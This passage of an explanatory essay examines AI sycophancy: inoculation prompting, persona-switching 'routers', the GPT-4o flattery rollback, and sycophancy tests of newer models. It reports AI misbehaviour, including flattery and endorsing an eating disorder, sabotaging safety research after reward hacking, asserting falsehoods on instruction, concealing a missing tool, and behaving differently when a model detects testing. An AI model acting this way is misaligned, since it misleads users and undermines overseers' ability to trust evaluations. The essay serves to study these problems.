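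Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. The model's state before training therefore matters even when the training data are bad, but this doesn't show that a better starting state would prevent the misalignment.

### Making a bad answer innocent

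Developers can also change what an answer implies about the character who gives it, without changing the base model. Suppose an honest assistant writes code with a security flaw once in a thousand requests, and a malicious one does so once in two. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 500. If the user has asked for flawed code, perhaps to teach a class about security, both assistants would write it, so the odds don't change.

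In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before training examples of insecure code, then removed it when they tested the model. The model still learned to write insecure code, but its broad misalignment almost disappeared. The same sentence also worked for two other sets of examples, including one in which the answers only expressed odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

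The wording of an inoculation prompt has to account for the behaviour being trained. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in code prevented the misalignment, but a similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. In another experiment, a prompt that relied on an invented association between a name and a habit worked only after the researchers had taught a small model that association. Tan and colleagues conclude that a suitable prompt makes the training examples less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the network to change its general behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a similar result from Anthropic in reinforcement learning. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks led it to sabotage safety research, and explicitly asking for the cheating during training prevented the sabotage.

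The closest test for flattery is in a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers and colleagues (2025). They trained a small Gemma model on math data that teaches sycophancy, then measured how often it agreed with users' wrong solutions. Adding a prompt during training stating that the user was correct usually made the model less sycophantic afterwards, both on the same kind of problem and on other tasks. Some wordings worked poorly, especially instructions to say the user was right.

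These results support the claim that training responds to what an answer implies about a character, a claim that both the critics and the honest-prior reply depend on. They don't show that honest personas start out more likely than approval-seeking ones, but they suggest a way to preserve any initial advantage honest personas have, by presenting the approved answer in a context where an honest character would also have given it. Ordinary ratings lack that context. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan usually hasn't asked to be flattered, so the praise is still evidence of a flatterer.

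An inoculated model can also still take on the unwanted character. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, telling the inoculated model "You write insecure code" brought back broad misalignment, although that sentence mentions only insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the inoculation could do the same, even when they had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller, but still present, when a model was trained on its own answers. RLHF also trains a model on its own answers, so it may be closer to this milder case.

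### When no persona wants approval

A strict version of the persona selection model treats fine-tuning only as conditioning, which would leave the network a pure predictor of text. Marks and colleagues consider this version somewhat too strong.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user is about to toss a coin to choose the assistant's next task. Heads meant a probability problem, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. Asked to continue the user's text, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the passage, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences shouldn't affect a pure prediction of how a coin will land. Marks and colleagues think the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, or that fine-tuning may have given the network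 preferences of its own. They don't think the experiment shows which explanation is right.

They also describe an intermediate possibility in which fine-tuning creates a "router", a simple mechanism for choosing personas. If developers train a model to keep users engaged, the network might learn to present one persona and switch to another when it detects that the user is losing interest. The system would then behave as if it wanted engagement, although none of its personas did.

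The same thing could happen with approval. For example, a sincere but enthusiastic business adviser might win approval from 90% of hopeful users and 40% of worried ones, while an equally sincere sceptic does the reverse. If half the users are hopeful and half are worried, either adviser alone wins approval 65% of the time. An honest adviser who weighs each plan on its merits might win approval from 75% of both groups. But a router that sends hopeful users to the enthusiast and worried users to the sceptic would win approval 90% of the time.

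Each adviser gives the same opinion to every user it meets, so neither is flattering or lying, but the router sends each user to the adviser who agrees with them. Marks and colleagues give a similar example of how a model could deceive without simulating a liar. A model that has to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could simulate someone who knows and lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who truthfully denies knowing about them.

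The router matters because the argument about approval usually compares one character with another. A large prior weight on honest personas protects against a flatterer or a deceiver, which would have to overtake them. It protects less against a router, which can use sincere characters that were already common. Base models already vary the character with the context, as with the hospital leaflet, so training would only have to change what determines the selection. Exact conditioning on each prompt would produce something close to this, since it can also favour a different persona on every prompt.

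A router would also be harder to find by looking for bad characters. A feature that responds to liars or flatterers might not fire, because the active persona believes what it says. Researchers would have to study the switching, for example by testing whether the active persona changes after a user shows displeasure and whether the new one suits that user better.

Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be crude. It would probably rely on simple cues and might stop working in situations unlike those in training, which would limit how well it could please unfamiliar kinds of users. Familiar kinds of users would still keep meeting advisers who happen to agree with them.

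## What deployed assistants show

Williams and colleagues used language models to play the users who rewarded bad advice. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on real users' ratings. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

The update changed GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

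OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared that week and attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback during an attempt to improve ChatGPT's default personality. On May 2, OpenAI added that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

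Changing how much weight each reward signal gets can reverse which reply training favours. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.2 lower than a frank one, and users' ratings score it 0.3 higher. If ratings make up a tenth of the total reward, the flattering reply scores 0.15 lower overall, and exact training with β = 0.05 divides the odds of the flattering reply relative to the frank one by 20. If ratings make up half, the flattering reply scores 0.05 higher, and training multiplies those odds by 2.7. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

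Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on real users, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

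The A/B test was a poor reason to overrule the testers, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of approval that had helped to train the model. Flattery that gets a thumbs-up in training will probably get one in the test too.

The backlash also suggests that a persona's approval rate can change over time, though the earlier arithmetic of repeated approvals treated it as fixed. A compliment that pleases people the first time may irritate them by the tenth. OpenAI said it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and that it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help against obvious flattery, but less against flattery that people don't recognise, such as the advice that participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called "objective".

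### One character or many separate answers

According to OpenAI, the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, as well as praising them. A compliment and an angry tirade read very differently, but both follow the user's mood, so this looks like one trait appearing in many settings. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the behaviour a bug in ChatGPT's "personality".

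The range of behaviour could also have arisen without a general tendency to seek approval. People can rate replies in every kind of conversation, so angry users may have rewarded replies that shared their anger, and doubtful users may have rewarded replies that confirmed their doubts. The model could then have learned each behaviour separately. Flattery on prompts where nobody had rewarded it would be better evidence of a general tendency, but with 500 million people using the product each week, there are few such prompts. OpenAI was also deliberately adjusting the default personality, so some of the change in tone may not have come from ratings.

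Individual conversations are just as hard to interpret. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts one, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder described embracing hunger pangs and dizziness and asked for affirmations to celebrate them. ChatGPT's reply included the line "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." A persona that seeks approval would write that, but so would one that carelessly writes whatever it is asked to. We would also need to see the previous version's reply to the same request before attributing this one to the update.

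*GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* discusses a Rolling Stone report on people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and points out that this had been happening for some time before the update made it much worse. Reweighting would produce this kind of increase in existing behaviour. But the increase doesn't show that the behaviour came from the base model, because OpenAI had already trained earlier versions of GPT-4o with reinforcement learning, and said in its first explanation that it regularly uses users' ratings to teach its models.

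### Whether newer models flatter less

Developers report large improvements since then. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores from OpenAI's tests of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model (64% lower) and 4 for GPT-5's reasoning version (72% lower). A review of developers' announcements, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), records that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. In June 2026, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging.

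The most detailed description of such a test is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Other Claude models probed the model in simulated scenarios over about 4,100 sessions, and a Claude model then scored its behaviour on several dozen measures. One was sycophancy, defined as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. Anthropic found the new model less sycophantic overall than its predecessors, but published the scores only as charts and warned that they are mainly useful for comparing models.

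The same model, though less sycophantic, was more likely than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt that told it to assert something it knew to be false, when the falsehood seemed fairly harmless. So a model can agree less with its users while deferring more to the company that writes its instructions. This model was also less warm than Claude Mythos 5 and more likely to dampen enthusiasm. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth increased sycophancy, and this model's lower sycophancy and lower warmth may be linked in the same way.

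Studies from outside the companies don't show the same decline. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plotted models' sycophancy against their release dates and found a small upward trend since 2024 that wasn't statistically significant. Every model gave more considerations for the user's position than against it. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models and found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for 3.0, close to where it started.

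*AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More* (Gubailovsky, 2026) describes a Stanford study by Owen Queen and a colleague. They took 50 well-known quirks of language models from earlier papers and repeated the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. They found that nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared from the newer models, but three had grown stronger, including sycophancy.

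These results can all be true. A developer usually compares a new model with its own previous one, on tests it uses while building the model, whereas the outside studies cover other companies' models and define sycophancy differently. GPT-4o was also so sycophantic that later models look better by comparison. The developers' figures show that particular companies reduced what they measured, but not that assistants in general have become less sycophantic.

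### Current models under pressure

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models current in September 2026. A language model played a user who sent five messages, adapting to the replies and pressing for a particular answer. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review wants help justifying the manipulation of test data. A judge model then read the whole conversation and recorded a failure if, for example, the assistant gave up a well-supported position without new evidence.

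Failure rates on the 390 sycophancy scenarios ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight models failed about half the time or more. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy. They also built two versions of each scenario and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept that one.

Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the assistant's first reply, and the most common kind was giving in to pressure. No model failed the opposite test, which required it to change its position when the user produced good evidence.

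Pulipaka and colleagues also changed the system prompt. They told the models to put accuracy first in one version, and asked for the same firmness with proportionate warmth in another. They tried the second version on four models and tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules.

| Model | Sycophantic with ordinary prompt | Sycophantic with firm but warm prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
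| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy further, to 7.4% for Gemini and 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra, but it made the models colder. In a separate set of 110 scenarios, Gemini's rate of ignoring or misrepresenting what users had shared about themselves rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. With the ordinary prompt, Grok was the least sycophantic model but also the coldest, with a rate of 26.4%.

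The prompts didn't change the models' parameters, so training hadn't removed the models' ability to answer frankly. The result resembles the experiment in which attributing answers to "Professor Smith" made more of them true. It fits the view that honest personas keep substantial weight after training and that how often they appear depends on context. But a persona that pleases whoever writes its instructions would also become franker when told to, so the result doesn't rule out approval-seeking.

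In real conversations, sycophancy also varies by subject. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), reports running an automatic classifier on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Pulipaka and colleagues likewise found the most failures in conversations about family and friends and the fewest in those about science and technology.

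If training had selected a flattering persona for the whole Assistant, the model should flatter about science as well. The uneven pattern looks more like the conditional personas that Dubiński and colleagues described, or like exact conditioning on each prompt, which makes a model frank where people welcome frankness. But people are also gentler when talking to friends than when discussing laboratory results, so a base model might show some of the same pattern before any training on ratings. On spiritual questions, where there is often no agreed answer, a classifier may count ordinary tact as sycophancy.

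### What the developers credit

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releasing models and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes that model's better general alignment to changes ranging from what the pretraining data contained to how responses were graded during reinforcement learning. Anthropic does not attribute its reported reduction in sycophancy to any particular change.

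A lower measured rate of sycophancy could have several causes, so it doesn't settle whether training on approval selects approval-seeking personas. Better pretraining data might have made honest personas more likely before training on approval began, as in the experiments of Tice and colleagues. Better grading might have stopped flattery from earning higher ratings. Developers might also have trained directly against flattery while ratings continued to favour it. In that last case, sycophancy could return as soon as the countermeasure weakened, which is roughly how OpenAI describes what happened to GPT-4o.

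### Why a product is a poor experiment

OpenAI would have to train two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the thumbs-up signal to isolate the effect of users' ratings. It has published no such comparison, and outsiders can't make one without its data and training system. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and writes that each of the changes "may have played a part".

Some of the flattery may not have come from the model's parameters. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A deployed assistant combines a model with a system prompt, stored memories and sometimes a second model that takes over when a safety filter intervenes. A change in any of these can look like a change of character.

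Complaints are an even weaker guide to deception. GPT-4o's flattery was crude enough for people to notice within days, but a deceptive assistant that pleased everyone would get good ratings and no complaints. A year without exposure is more reassuring the more likely such an assistant was to be caught. Suppose the odds at release are 90 to 1 that an assistant is honest. If a deceptive one would have had a 90% chance of exposure in its first year, a year without exposure raises the odds to 900 to 1. If the chance was only 1%, the odds rise to just about 91 to 1.

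Withdrawing models after users complain about flattery also selects for models whose flattery people don't notice, unless developers test for it.

Such tests are possible when the tester knows more than the user would. OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and checked whether the models admitted this in their final message. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. A user who received a plausible answer might never have known that the model couldn't search. However, the test detects only the kind of concealment that the testers thought to set up, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

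Language models now often detect when they are being tested. When Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.
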